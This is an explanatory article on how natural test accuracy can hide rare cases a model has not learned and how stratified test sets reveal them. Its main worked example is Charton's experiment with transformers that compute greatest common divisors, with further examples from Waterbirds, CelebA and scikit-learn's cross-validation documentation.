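# Why high test accuracy can hide cases a model has not learned, and how stratified test sets reveal them

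## How test accuracy weights common and rare cases

Test accuracy is the share of test examples that a machine-learning model answers correctly. Developers keep these examples out of training, so the score estimates how the model will do on new inputs. In most tasks, some kinds of case are far more common than others, and an ordinary test set includes each kind in proportion to how often it occurs. A model can therefore fail completely on many rare kinds and still score 95%.

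One remedy is a stratified test set, which contains a chosen number of examples of each kind of case, usually the same number for all, so that researchers can judge each kind separately. Learned arithmetic is convenient for comparing the two types of test set because a program can check every answer and anyone can compute how common each kind of case is. The same problem arises in image recognition, medicine, driving and language models, where those frequencies are harder to know.

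### Natural, stratified and worst-group accuracy

A stratum (plural strata) is a group of test cases that share a property, such as the same correct answer or the same number of carries in an addition. Suppose a test set has N examples, of which n_k belong to stratum k, and the model answers c_k of those correctly. The share of the stratum is p_k = n_k / N, and the per-stratum accuracy is a_k = c_k / n_k. Overall accuracy is the total number of correct answers divided by N. With K strata, this comes to

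(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K) / N = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + p_K a_K.

In a natural test set, each kind of case appears as often as ordinary sampling of inputs produces it. The sum above is the model's natural accuracy, which weights each stratum by its share. Stratified accuracy is the plain average, (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_K) / K, which weights every stratum equally. Worst-group accuracy is the smallest of the a_k.

In an invented example, a task has three strata that make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the test cases. A model that is always right on the first two and always wrong on the third has an overall accuracy of 99%.

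| Stratum | Share | Accuracy | Points added to natural accuracy | Points added to stratified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 100% | 90 | 33.3 |
| Uncommon | 9% | 100% | 9 | 33.3 |
| Rare | 1% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 99 | 66.7 |

Failing every case in a stratum lowers natural accuracy by at most that stratum's share of the test set. If a model fails every case in a stratum with a 1% share, its worst-group accuracy is zero, but its natural accuracy drops by only one point. A model can therefore score 95% while failing every case in any group of strata whose shares add up to 5%. When a task has many rare kinds of case, that 5% can include most of them. *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor* (Charton, 2023) reports this pattern in small neural networks that compute divisors.

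Gaps of this size also occur with real images. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds, a data set in which waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, made up 56 of 4,795 training images, or 1.2%. The fully trained network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. They also trained a network to tell blond hair from dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Fully trained, it scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. These gaps did not appear in training accuracy, which was at least 99.9% in every group for both fully trained networks.

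### What the equal weights mean

In classification, the model picks one label from a fixed list. When the strata are those labels, stratified accuracy is also called macro recall, macro average or balanced accuracy. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) interprets macro recall as an estimate of the probability that the model correctly labels an item drawn at random from a randomly chosen class. Macro recall also equals ordinary accuracy after rescaling every class to the same size.

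In one of Opitz's examples, a classifier correctly labels 15 of 25 items in class x and 10 of 15 in class y, so its accuracy is 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. Doubling the number of class y items, with errors in the same proportion, raises accuracy to 35 out of 55, or 63.6%, although the classifier is the same and its macro recall stays at 63.3%.

The equal weights also remove the advantage of always predicting the most common class. In the three-stratum example, if the strata were classes, a model that did this would have a natural accuracy of 90% but a stratified accuracy of 33.3%, no better than random guessing. Opitz compares macro recall to a bookmaker's fair odds. Each prediction costs one coin, and a correct one pays the inverse of the class's share. A correct prediction therefore pays 1.11 coins for the 90% class and 100 coins for the 1% class, and a player who always bets on the most common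 class breaks even.

"Balanced accuracy" has no single agreed definition in the literature, so comparing published figures requires checking the formula. *Metrics and scoring*, part of the user guide for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, defines it as the average of per-class recall, as above. The guide also lists two other definitions. One takes the lower of recall and precision (the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct) for each class and averages these values.

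Stratified accuracy also depends on how finely the strata are divided. Splitting the common stratum of the invented example into nine strata of 10% each raises stratified accuracy from 66.7% to 90.9%, because the model now gets every case right in ten of the eleven strata. Natural accuracy stays at 99%. A stratified score therefore means little without a list of its strata.

Dividing the strata more finely can lower worst-group accuracy or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes this measure in its evaluation as a guide to performance when the test data lean heavily towards the hardest group. Sagawa and colleagues make this mathematically precise. Accuracy on any mixture of the strata is a weighted average of the a_k, so it cannot fall below the smallest a_k. Worst-group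 accuracy is therefore the lowest score that any remixing of the same strata could produce, as long as the model's accuracy within each stratum stays the same.

### Why a larger random test set does not help

The model in the invented example would still score about 99% on a much larger random test set. A random test set of N examples contains, on average, N × p_k examples of stratum k. With 100 examples, the expected number from the 1% stratum is one, and there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that the set contains none. With a million examples, the expected number is 10,000. The model gets all of those wrong but still scores 99%, because it answers the other 990,000 correctly. A larger sample makes the estimate of the weighted sum more precise but doesn't change the weights.

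A larger random test set eventually contains enough rare examples to score separately, but collecting them this way is wasteful. The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest whole number that divides both; for 8 and 12 it is 4. Among pairs chosen at random from a wide range, the share with GCD k is 6/(π²k²). Charton's natural test set has 100,000 pairs, so by this formula it should contain about 60,800 pairs with GCD 1, 608 with GCD 10 and 6 with GCD 100. Finding 1,000 pairs with GCD 100 by random sampling would take about 16 million pairs on average. Charton's stratified test set also has 100,000 pairs, but it includes about 1,000 for every GCD from 1 to 100.

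### Two ambiguous words: "uniform" and "stratified"

Charton uses two test sets. The natural set has uniform operands (the input numbers), so every whole number up to a million is equally likely to appear in a pair. In the stratified set, the outcomes (the correct results) are uniform instead. Uniform operands usually give very unequal outcomes. For example, with two fair dice, each of the 36 pairs of faces is equally likely, but a total of 7 comes up six times as often as a total of 2.

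Making the outcomes equally common also changes the distribution of the operands. In a natural set of random pairs, both numbers are even about a quarter of the time. In Charton's stratified set, both are even about half the time, because half of the divisors from 1 to 100 are even. Calling a data set "uniform" is therefore incomplete without saying which quantity is uniform.

The term "stratified" is more confusing, because in ordinary machine-learning software it means nearly the opposite. Such software often divides data into folds, parts that take turns as the test set. Scikit-learn's *StratifiedKFold* makes its folds by "preserving the percentage of samples for each class", according to its documentation. This keeps the natural proportions, whereas a stratified test set in Charton's sense removes them.

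An example in scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* splits 50 examples, 45 of one class and 5 of another, into three folds. With stratification, the first two test folds each contain 15 common and 2 rare examples, and the third contains 15 and 1. Splitting in file order puts 17 common examples and no rare ones in each of the first two folds, and all five rare examples in the third. Stratification prevents such gaps, which can leave some metrics undefined or cause program errors. *Cross-validation* describes this as solving an engineering problem rather than a statistical one, and adds that stratification can make scores look more stable across folds than they really are when classes are rare.

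This kind of stratification keeps the natural weights. A model that always predicts the common class gets 15 of the 17 examples in the first stratified fold right, or 88%, but it would get 50% on a test set with equal numbers of each class. Plain accuracy that a paper reports on this kind of "stratified split" is therefore natural accuracy, provided that the original data had natural proportions.

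### Grouping an existing test set, or building a new one

The easiest way to get per-stratum scores is to sort the examples in a hold-out, a random part of the data that developers set aside for testing, into strata. This requires a record of which stratum each example belongs to, and the rare strata stay as small as they were in the random sample. Building a new test set lets developers choose how many examples each stratum contains, but they must be able to produce or find more of the rare cases.

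A test set is easy to balance in arithmetic because a program can generate the problems. For each test pair, Charton's program picks a greatest common divisor k between 1 and 100, picks two numbers up to a million divided by k that have no common factor, and multiplies both by k. Photographs are harder to balance. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the Waterbirds test set only because they had made the images themselves, cutting each bird out of its photograph and pasting it onto a new background. In their training set, 95% of waterbirds had water behind them and 95% of landbirds had land. In the test set, each type of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds. For CelebA, the researchers could not generate more photographs of blond men, so they used the official test set and grouped the photographs in it.

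Researchers made a larger test set for MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. They could not compute scores by group on the official test set, which was accessible only through an online leaderboard, so they pooled the training and development data, shuffled them and set aside 30% for testing. The smallest group made up 0.7% of their training set. At that rate, the official development set, which is 5% of the data, would contain roughly 160 examples from that group, and their larger test set about 900.

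A deliberately constructed test set doesn't keep the natural proportions of common and rare cases, so raw accuracy on it doesn't measure accuracy at those proportions. To restore the natural proportions for Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues averaged the accuracies of the groups, weighting each group by its share of the skewed training set.

Stratified testing differs from testing on kinds of input that were excluded from training, which scikit-learn also supports through its group splits. If a medical data set has several samples from each patient, a group split keeps all of a patient's samples on one side of the division, so the test measures how well the model performs on new patients. The rare strata of a stratified test set usually do appear in training, but in small numbers. For example, every 300,000 of Charton's uniformly sampled training pairs should include about 18 with a greatest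 common divisor of 100. A model that fails on those pairs has failed to learn from scarce examples, whereas one that fails on an excluded kind of input has failed to extrapolate, and the two failures may need different fixes.

### What natural accuracy is good for

Natural accuracy estimates how often a model will be right when its users' inputs come in the same mix as the test set. A user who sends the invented model 1,000 typical inputs should expect about 10 errors, not the 333 implied by its stratified accuracy of 66.7%. In Charton's case, natural accuracy is the probability that a model finds the right divisor for two random integers up to a million, so it is the correct figure for a user whose inputs are random integers.

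The estimate fails when the mix of common and rare cases changes. Opitz notes that accuracy depends strictly on the class shares in a particular data set. If the rare stratum grew from 1% of inputs to 10%, the same model would be right 90% of the time instead of 99%, and its errors would be ten times as frequent. The new accuracy can be calculated from the per-stratum accuracies and the new shares, but not from the original score alone.

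## Greatest common divisors: high accuracy with few answers learned

A small neural network can correctly find the greatest common divisor of 95% of random number pairs and still get 72 of the divisors from 1 to 100 wrong. Charton published this result at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, along with three rules that predict nearly all of the networks' outputs, including their mistakes. The frequency of each divisor follows a simple formula, so anyone who knows which divisors a network has learned can calculate its accuracy on random pairs by hand.

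### The task, the encoding and the two test sets

Charton treats the task as translation. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes a sequence of symbols representing two whole numbers and outputs a sequence representing their GCD. Each number is written as a plus sign, which also marks where the number starts, followed by its digits in a chosen base B. For the pair 160 and 120 in base 10, the input is "+ 1 6 0 + 1 2 0" and the correct output is "+ 4 0". In base 30, which has digits from 0 to 29, 160 is 5 × 30 + 10, so the input is "+ 5 10 + 4 0" and the correct output is "+ 1 10".

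The base determines which divisors are easy to spot. In base 10, the last digit of a number shows whether 2, 5 or 10 divides it, but not whether 3 or 7 does. In base 30, the last digit also shows whether 3 divides the number. The base also affects the length of the input. A number just under a million has 20 digits in base 2 but two in base 1000, where the network has to handle a thousand different digits.

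The standard network has 4 layers and, in base 10, about 34 million parameters (the values that training adjusts). The training program keeps generating new pairs, drawing both numbers uniformly from 1 to a million. There are 10¹² possible pairs, so a test pair has almost never appeared in training, and the network can't score well by memorising. Charton tests the network after each epoch of 300,000 training pairs.

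Each test set contains 100,000 pairs. The program draws the natural set the same way as the training pairs. For the stratified set, it first picks the answer k, then multiplies two coprime numbers (numbers with no common factor above 1) by k. If k is 12, for example, it draws the two numbers from 1 to 83,333. It would reject 35 and 1,001, because 7 divides both and the finished pair would have a GCD of 84 instead of 12. It would accept 35 and 1,002, which give the test pair 420 and 12,024.

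### How often each answer occurs

A random whole number is a multiple of k with probability 1/k, so both numbers in a pair are multiples of k with probability 1/k². For k to be their greatest common divisor, dividing both by k must also leave coprime numbers. This happens with essentially the same probability, c, for every k, so the probability that the GCD is k is c/k², an inverse-square law. These probabilities must add up to 1, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6, so c is 6/π², or about 0.608. This gives the share quoted earlier, 6/(π²k²).

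The law is exact only for an unlimited range of numbers, but it is very accurate for small answers when the range is a million. The table compares the expected make-up of the natural and stratified sets.

| Correct answer | Share of natural set | Pairs in natural set (about) | Pairs in stratified set (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 60,790 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 15.2% | 15,200 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 6,750 | 1,000 |
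| 4 | 3.8% | 3,800 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 2,430 | 1,000 |
| 6 to 10 | 5.2% | 5,240 | 5,000 |
| 11 to 100 | 5.2% | 5,180 | 90,000 |
| Over 100 | 0.6% | 600 | 0 |

The answers from 11 to 100 make up 90% of the stratified set but only about 5% of the natural set. A network that had learned only the answers from 1 to 12 would score 95.1% on the natural set.

### Accuracy and learned answers in different bases

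Charton reports each network's natural accuracy and the number of answers from 1 to 100 that it gets right on the stratified set. The table shows eight of the 20 bases in the main experiment, with the best of six runs for each.

| Base | Primes that divide the base | Natural accuracy | Answers learned, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 15 | 3, 5 | 71.7% | 9 |
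| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 94.7% | 27 |
| 31 | 31 | 61.3% | 2 |
| 60 | 2, 3, 5 | 95.0% | 28 |
| 211 | 211 | 61.3% | 1 |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 96.8% | 38 |

The base-211 network has learned only the answer 1, which it gives for almost every pair. Its 61.3% accuracy is the share of coprime pairs, within sampling error. The base-420 network has nearly perfect accuracy on random pairs, but it fails on 62 of the first 100 answers. By the inverse-square law, pairs with those 62 answers make up only 2.7% of the natural set.

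The two scores can also rank networks differently. The base-15 network has learned two more answers than the base-2 network, but its natural accuracy is ten points lower. Pairs with a GCD of 2 make up 15.2% of the natural set, and of the two, only the base-2 network gets them right. The base-15 network's learned answers other than 1 together account for a smaller share of the set.

Worst-group accuracy does not help compare these networks. Each gets almost every pair wrong for at least one answer, so its worst-group accuracy is about zero whether it has learned one answer or 38.

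### Three rules that predict the output

The networks' errors follow a pattern. Charton sorted the stratified test pairs by their correct answer k, looked at what the network most often output for each k, and summarised the results in three rules:

1. The network gives the same output, f(k), for almost all pairs (99.9%) whose GCD is k.
2. The answers that it gets right are products of the primes that divide the base.
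3. The output f(k) is the largest correctly predicted answer that divides k.

In base 10, the learned answers up to 100 are 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. For a pair whose GCD is 15, the network outputs 5, because 5 is the largest learned answer that divides 15. For the same reason, it outputs 1 for a GCD of 7 and 20 for a GCD of 60. The table gives more examples from Charton's detailed results, with correct outputs in bold.

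| Correct answer | Base 2 | Base 10 | Base 30 | Base 31 | Base 420 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **7** |
| 15 | 1 | 5 | **15** | 1 | **15** |
| 60 | 4 | 20 | **60** | 1 | **60** |
| 62 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 31 | 2 |
| 98 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

The evidence for the first rule is strong. Charton lists the most common output for every GCD from 1 to 100 in six bases. In all 600 cases, at least 98.7% of the test pairs with that GCD produce that output.

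The rules suggest how the networks work, although Charton inferred this from their outputs and did not examine their internal calculations. In a prime base, a network could count the zeros at the end of each number and use the smaller count. In base 2, 8 is 1000 and 12 is 1100, so the smaller count is two and the network outputs 2² = 4, which is correct. The numbers 7 and 14 are 111 and 1110, so the smaller count is zero and the network outputs 2⁰ = 1, although the correct answer is 7. In a composite base, the last few digits also show whether a number is divisible by some numbers that are not powers of the base. For example, a number in base 10 is a multiple of 25 exactly when it ends in 00, 25, 50 or 75, and a network can learn those four endings.

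Charton adds that networks in practice learn only the divisors that can be tested for using the last two digits. This fits the larger composite bases. In base 210, for example, two digits are enough to test for divisibility by 4 but not by 8, and the network learned 4 but not 8. The claim does not fit the smaller bases, where networks learned 16 in base 10, which takes four digits to test for, and 64 in base 2, which takes six.

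In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Charton wrote that the networks use "representation shortcuts" to get a small number of easy but common cases right. These shortcuts are not a general method for finding common divisors. The standard method, Euclid's algorithm, works for any pair of numbers in any base. It repeatedly replaces the larger number with the remainder from dividing it by the smaller one.

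A related experiment is consistent with this. Charton trained transformers of the same design to reduce fractions to lowest terms, which requires dividing out the GCD, and the best one got 0.21% of cases right. The program drew the common factor uniformly from 1 up to 100,000 or a million, so small common factors were rare. The comparison is loose because the network also had to write two numbers instead of one.

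Charton also draws a more favourable conclusion from the first rule, that the network "can tell whether two input pairs have the same GCD", but the results support only a weaker claim. The base-10 network gives the same output for all pairs with a GCD of 3, but it also gives that output for pairs with a GCD of 1, 7 or 9. It sorts the hundred answers into 13 groups and cannot distinguish between answers in the same group.

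### Common answers that the networks miss

A network can miss a common answer and still learn a much rarer one. In base 10, 3 is the third most common answer and is correct for 6.8% of all training pairs, but the network outputs 1 for those pairs. It learns the answer 100, which occurs about 1,100 times less often than 3. Multiples of 100 end in two zeros in base 10, whereas a test for divisibility by 3 has to use every digit.

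The base-10 network's natural accuracy is therefore low partly because it fails on a few common answers. Of the 15.7 percentage points it should lose according to the inverse-square law, the answer 3 accounts for 6.8, 6 for 1.7 and 7 for 1.2. The base-420 network gets every answer from 1 to 10 right, so its failures are all on rare answers and barely lower its natural accuracy.

### Why the stratified score is a count of learned answers

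Stratified accuracy is the average of the accuracies on 100 strata, one for each answer. By the first rule, each is close to 100% or zero. An average of 13% therefore means the network has learned 13 answers and none of the other 87. Without the rule, the same average could come from a network that got every answer right 13% of the time, or 26 answers right half the time.

The rule breaks down briefly while a network is learning a new answer. In one base-1000 run, Charton found that the network sometimes answered 16 and sometimes 32 for pairs with a GCD of 32. To determine when a network learns a new prime, Charton counts an answer as learned once the network gets it right 90% of the time. With about 1,000 test pairs for each answer, sampling error is too small to make 90% accuracy look like zero.

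On other mathematical tasks, a model can get only some of the cases in a class right. *Int2Int* (Charton, 2025), a manual for software that trains transformers on mathematical problems, describes a network that predicts the rank of an elliptic curve, a whole number that describes how many rational solutions the curve's equation has. After 100 epochs, the network was right for 88.7% of the curves with rank 1, 14.6% of those with rank 0 and 4.1% of those with rank 2, so its stratified accuracy could not be read as a count of learned ranks. Its overall accuracy was 49.9%, barely above the 49.6% it would have reached on the test curves by always answering 1.

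The same manual contains a log of a short GCD run in base 1000, evaluated on a natural test set of 10,000 pairs grouped by answer. After one epoch, or about six minutes of training, the network had learned eight answers.

| Correct answer | Test pairs | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,949 | 5,948 |
| 2 | 1,593 | 1,591 |
| 4 | 375 | 371 |
| 5 | 244 | 244 |
| 8 | 93 | 93 |
| 10 | 63 | 63 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
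| 40 | 3 | 3 |
| All others | 1,670 | 0 |

The correct outputs add up to 8,323, or 83.23%, which matches the total in the log, although the manual's text gives 84.6%. The log shows that grouping a natural test set can be enough to reveal the pattern for common answers, but grouping provides little evidence about rare ones. The result for 40 depends on three pairs, and a set of this size contains, on average, fewer than one pair with a GCD of 100.

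The score also depends on the largest answer included in the stratified set. If the set included only the answers from 1 to 10, the base-420 network would score 100% instead of 38%, and the base-10 network would score 60% instead of 13%. Charton's limit of 100 is reasonable because it covers 99.4% of random pairs, but a statement such as "the network has learned 38% of the answers" is true only for that limit.

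### Calculating natural accuracy from the learned answers

If a network is right on every pair whose GCD is on its list of learned answers and wrong on all others, its natural accuracy is the sum of 6/(π²k²) over the list. For the 13 answers in base 10, this is

(6/π²) × (1 + 1/2² + 1/4² + 1/5² + 1/8² + 1/10² + 1/16² + 1/20² + 1/25² + 1/40² + 1/50² + 1/80² + 1/100²)

= 0.6079 × 1.3874 = 84.3%.

The measured accuracy was 84.7%. A single test on 100,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, so the difference from the calculated accuracy is larger than one would expect from one test. However, Charton reports the best of six runs, and the program generates a new natural test set after every epoch, so the published figure may come from a test set with slightly more easy pairs. The measured scores in the other bases discussed here are also slightly higher than the calculated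 ones.

Natural accuracy can be estimated without a list by assuming that the network learns every product of the primes that divide its base, however large. The sum then splits into one factor for each prime. For the prime 2 the factor is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3, and for any prime p it is p²/(p² − 1). Natural accuracy is 6/π² times the product of these factors. In base 10, this gives 0.6079 × 4/3 × 25/24 = 84.4%. The extra 0.1 points come from answers such as 32 and 64, which the actual network had not learned.

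An appendix to the paper also lists theoretical accuracies, some of which are wrong. It gives 88.6% for base 10 and 80.3% for base 15, the latter far above the measured 71.7%. The table compares these values with the two calculations above.

| Base | Sum over learned answers | Product over primes | Theoretical value in the paper | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.3% | 84.4% | 88.6% | 84.7% |
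| 15 | 71.2% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 71.7% |
| 30 | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 94.7% |
| 31 | 60.9% | 60.9% | 60.9% | 61.3% |
| 420 | 96.6% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 96.8% |

The problem lies in how the appendix combines primes. For a base with a single prime p, Charton correctly gives the accuracy as A(p) = (6/π²) × p²/(p² − 1). For two primes p and q, the paper's formula is

1 − (π²/6) × (1 − A(p)) × (1 − A(q)).

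The product over primes is instead equal to

(π²/6) × A(p) × A(q).

The paper's formula multiplies the failure rates where it should multiply the success rates. Base 2021, whose prime factors are 43 and 47, shows the error clearly. A network that had learned only products of these primes would get the answers 1, 43 and 47 right, which account for 60.9% of random pairs, but the paper's formula gives about 75%. For base 15, the formula gives 80.9%, so the 80.3% in the paper seems to contain another error.

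Charton suggests that measured accuracy can fall below the theoretical value when a network has not learned some powers of the primes. This does happen, but it accounts for only about 0.1 points of the 3.9-point gap in base 10. The error in the paper's formula for the theoretical value does not affect the measured scores or the three rules. With the correct formula, the gaps in bases 10 and 15 shrink to half a point or less, so the rules fit the measurements better than the paper suggests.

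### Learning in steps

The networks learn answers in batches, so the number of learned answers rises in steps. When a network learns a new power of a prime, it also learns the products of that power and the answers it has already learned. Charton describes the steps for base 30. The last column of the table gives the natural accuracy that the inverse-square law implies at each step.

| Time | New answers | Total learned | Calculated natural accuracy |
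|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | Products of {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 9} and {1, 5} | 17 | 93.2% |
| Around epoch 50 | 25, 50, 75, 100 | 21 | 93.4% |
| Around epoch 220 | 8, 24, 40, 72 | 25 | 94.5% |
| Around epoch 660 | 27, 54 | 27 | 94.6% |

The measured accuracy in base 30 reached 93% after six epochs. Over the next 650 epochs, or nearly 200 million training pairs, the network learned ten more answers, which increased the number it had learned by more than half. These answers could raise its natural accuracy by only 1.3 points, so a developer who watched natural accuracy alone might have stopped training after those six epochs.

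The order of the steps again depends on more than frequency. The network learned to identify a GCD of 25 long before a GCD of 8, although pairs with a GCD of 8 are about ten times as common. In base 30, the last two digits of a number are enough to test whether it is divisible by 25, but testing for 8 or 27 takes the last three.

In large bases, networks trained for long enough also learn some small primes that do not divide the base. In one base-1000 run, the network had learned 13 answers after 84 epochs, all of them products of 2s and 5s. For the next 100 epochs, the training loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) stayed flat, and the network seemed to have stopped learning. At epoch 188 it was right on 0.2% of pairs with a GCD of 3, and five epochs later it was right on 93%. By epoch 220 it had also learned other multiples of 3, each the product of 3 and an answer it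 had already learned, for a total of 22 answers. It still output the largest learned answer that divided the correct one.

Natural accuracy does rise noticeably at a step like this one, because 3 is a common answer. The nine new answers add 9.4 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for the four that the base-30 network learned around epoch 50. In base 2023 (7 × 17²), learning 2, 3 and 4 along with their products raised natural accuracy from 63% to 91%, though the network had still learned only 16 of the answers from 1 to 100.

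The networks learned all the products of the base's prime factors within 5 epochs in base 625 and within 15 in base 4000, but took about 600 epochs in both bases to learn another prime. Networks learn the small primes roughly in order of size, with exceptions such as the base-2023 network, which learned 3 before 2. A network that has not learned an answer by the end of training might therefore have learned it with more epochs.

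Charton compares this late learning to "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to do well on new ones. Charton acknowledges that the comparison is partial, because these networks constantly receive new pairs and have no fixed set to memorise. They resemble grokking only in improving suddenly after a long plateau.

### Larger networks and other designs

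Using a larger network made little difference to accuracy. Charton trained networks ranging from one layer and 0.3 million parameters to 24 layers and 714 million. In base 10, the smallest scored 84.2% and the largest 83.3%. In base 30, they scored 93.3% and 93.4%, and in base 31 every size scored between 61.1% and 61.4%. One result for base 12 is 81.4% while the others are about 91%, which may be a misprint.

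These comparisons use only natural accuracy, so they could hide differences in how many answers the networks learned. In base 10, three of the largest networks scored 83.3% or 83.4%, while most of the others scored between 84.2% and 84.7%. By calculation, a network that had not learned 8, 16, 40 and 80 would score 83.1%, so the gap of about one point would fit nine learned answers for the lower-scoring networks and 13 for the others. In base 30, some networks scored near 93.5% and others near 94.7%, which may reflect whether they had learned 8. These explanations are guesses, because the paper does not report the number of learned answers for these runs. Size did not give the networks a general method, since even the largest scored 61% in base 31.

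Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, show the same pattern as transformers. Charton trained two kinds on the same uniform operands, and after 500 epochs they had learned 15 answers in base 10, 2 in base 31 and up to 38 in base 420. Changing the mix of training examples had a much larger effect than changing the size or design of the network.

### Charton's conclusion about benchmarks

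Charton writes that these results "show the limits of naive, benchmark-based evaluations on arithmetic tasks", because models can reach 95% accuracy on held-out random examples while getting only a handful of different answers right. "A handful" slightly exaggerates how little the networks had learned, since those that scored about 95% had learned 27 or 28 of the first 100 answers. It is still a fair description of the test, because learning a dozen answers would be enough for that score.

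Even a carefully built random test set can hide cases a network has not learned. The natural set had almost no overlap with the training data and no labelling errors, and its scores are correct for random integers. But a score of 95% on it does not show that the network can compute greatest common divisors.

The stratified score corrects that conclusion, but it doesn't explain the failures. A network that output a random number whenever it had not learned the answer could also get 13 answers out of 100 right. Charton found the three rules by looking at the wrong outputs for each correct answer separately, which was possible because the stratified set had about 1,000 examples of each.

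## Balanced training data: when the stratified score is high and natural accuracy is low

The networks described so far trained on pairs in natural proportions, so about 61% of their training examples had a GCD of 1. Charton also trained networks on mixes with more small numbers, more rare answers or both, and scored them on the same two test sets. Some of these networks learned more than 90 of the GCDs from 1 to 100. But in the most evenly balanced runs, networks failed on the most common answers, which barely lowered their stratified scores.

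### Log-uniform operands and outcomes

When a program draws whole numbers uniformly up to a million, 90% of them are larger than 100,000, so the training data contain almost no easy examples such as the GCD of 6 and 9. A log-uniform distribution gives each number k a probability proportional to 1/k. Charton's program draws operands this way by picking a real number x uniformly between 0 and the natural logarithm of a million, computing e^x and rounding it to a whole number. One-digit numbers are then about as common as six-digit ones. Both numbers are below 10 in 3% of the training pairs, and below 100 in 11%. Charton compares these small examples to the multiplication tables that children memorise.

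A calculation shows that log-uniform operands make large GCDs even rarer, although Charton writes that they have no effect on the distribution of outcomes. A GCD of 100 occurs only a little over half as often as it does with uniform operands. Networks that learn more GCDs from log-uniform operands therefore do so without seeing more examples of the rare ones.

For log-uniform outcomes, the program builds pairs as it does for the stratified test set, but picks each answer k from 1 to 100 with probability proportional to 1/k. This cuts the share of pairs with a GCD of 1 from 61% to 19% and makes a GCD of 100 about 32 times as common.

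The table shows how many answers networks learned in base 2401 (7⁴) from seven training mixes. The shares in the third column are calculated. Training lasted between 700 and 1,300 epochs, so small differences mean little.

| Training operands | Training outcomes | Training pairs with GCD 1 | Answers learned, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Natural | 61% | 14 |
| Uniform | Log-uniform | 19% | 16 |
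| Log-uniform | Natural | 62% | 73 |
| Log-uniform | Log-uniform | 19% | 89 |
| Log-uniform | Proportional to 1/√k | 5% | 92 |
| Log-uniform | Uniform | 1% | 90 |
| Uniform | Uniform | 1% | 98 |

Log-uniform outcomes made little difference in most bases when the operands were uniform. The number of learned answers rose from 1 to 18 in base 211 and from 22 to 62 in the best base-10,000 run, but it fell in four of the 35 bases. Charton also tried making only 5% of the training pairs uniform in their outcomes. The base-30 network then learned its 27 answers in 175 epochs instead of 660, but the change reduced the number of learned answers in 11 of 17 larger bases and increased it in none.

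The distribution of operands also mattered more than the distribution of outcomes on a second arithmetic task. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained networks to find the remainder when a^b is divided by c, with a and b up to a million and c up to 100. The training data had either uniform or log-uniform a and b, and its outcomes were either left unbalanced or made uniform. On a test set with uniform outcomes, networks trained on uniform operands scored 13.2% with unbalanced outcomes and 28.1% with uniform ones. With log-uniform a and b, they scored 80.4% and 79.2%. The easy examples that log-uniform operands supply seem the more likely reason for the improvement. Africa and colleagues suggest instead that log-uniform operands help by making the outcomes less unequal, but the remainder is always smaller than c, so small remainders should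 stay more common whatever the distribution of a and b.

### More answers, lower natural accuracy

In base 2401, the network trained on log-uniform operands alone has a natural accuracy of 99.1% and has learned 73 answers. The network trained on log-uniform outcomes as well has a natural accuracy of 97.8% and has learned 89, so the two scores rank the networks in opposite order. Charton tested both mixes in 36 bases. Adding log-uniform outcomes lowered natural accuracy in all 36 and increased the number of learned answers in 34. The table gives five examples, each from the best of three runs.

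| Base | Log-uniform operands only: natural accuracy | Answers learned | Log-uniform operands and outcomes: natural accuracy | Answers learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.4% | 25 | 16.5% | 17 |
| 10 | 97.6% | 48 | 94.3% | 65 |
| 420 | 98.1% | 59 | 96.4% | 88 |
| 1000 | 99.1% | 71 | 97.9% | 91 |
| 2401 | 99.1% | 73 | 97.8% | 89 |

Someone who needs the GCD of random integers would get more than twice as many errors from the second base-2401 network as from the first, even though accuracy drops by only 1.3 points.

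The errors also fall on different answers. The first base-2401 network misses the 16 primes from 29 to 97, eight of their multiples, and 49, 81 and 98. By the inverse-square law, these answers make up 0.5% of random pairs, and answers over 100 make up another 0.6%. Together, these two groups account for the network's errors, so it is almost always right on common answers.

The base-1000 network trained on log-uniform operands and outcomes scored 97.9% on random pairs, which is lower than the same calculation predicts. According to Charton, the best networks of this kind miss only the nine primes from 59 to 97, which are the GCDs of 0.1% of random pairs. Even if the network also missed every GCD over 100, it should score 99.3%. The other 1.4 points must come from errors on GCDs that it has supposedly learned. Errors on about 2% of the pairs with a GCD of 1 would be enough to explain the gap,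 although Charton does not report which GCDs the errors occur on.

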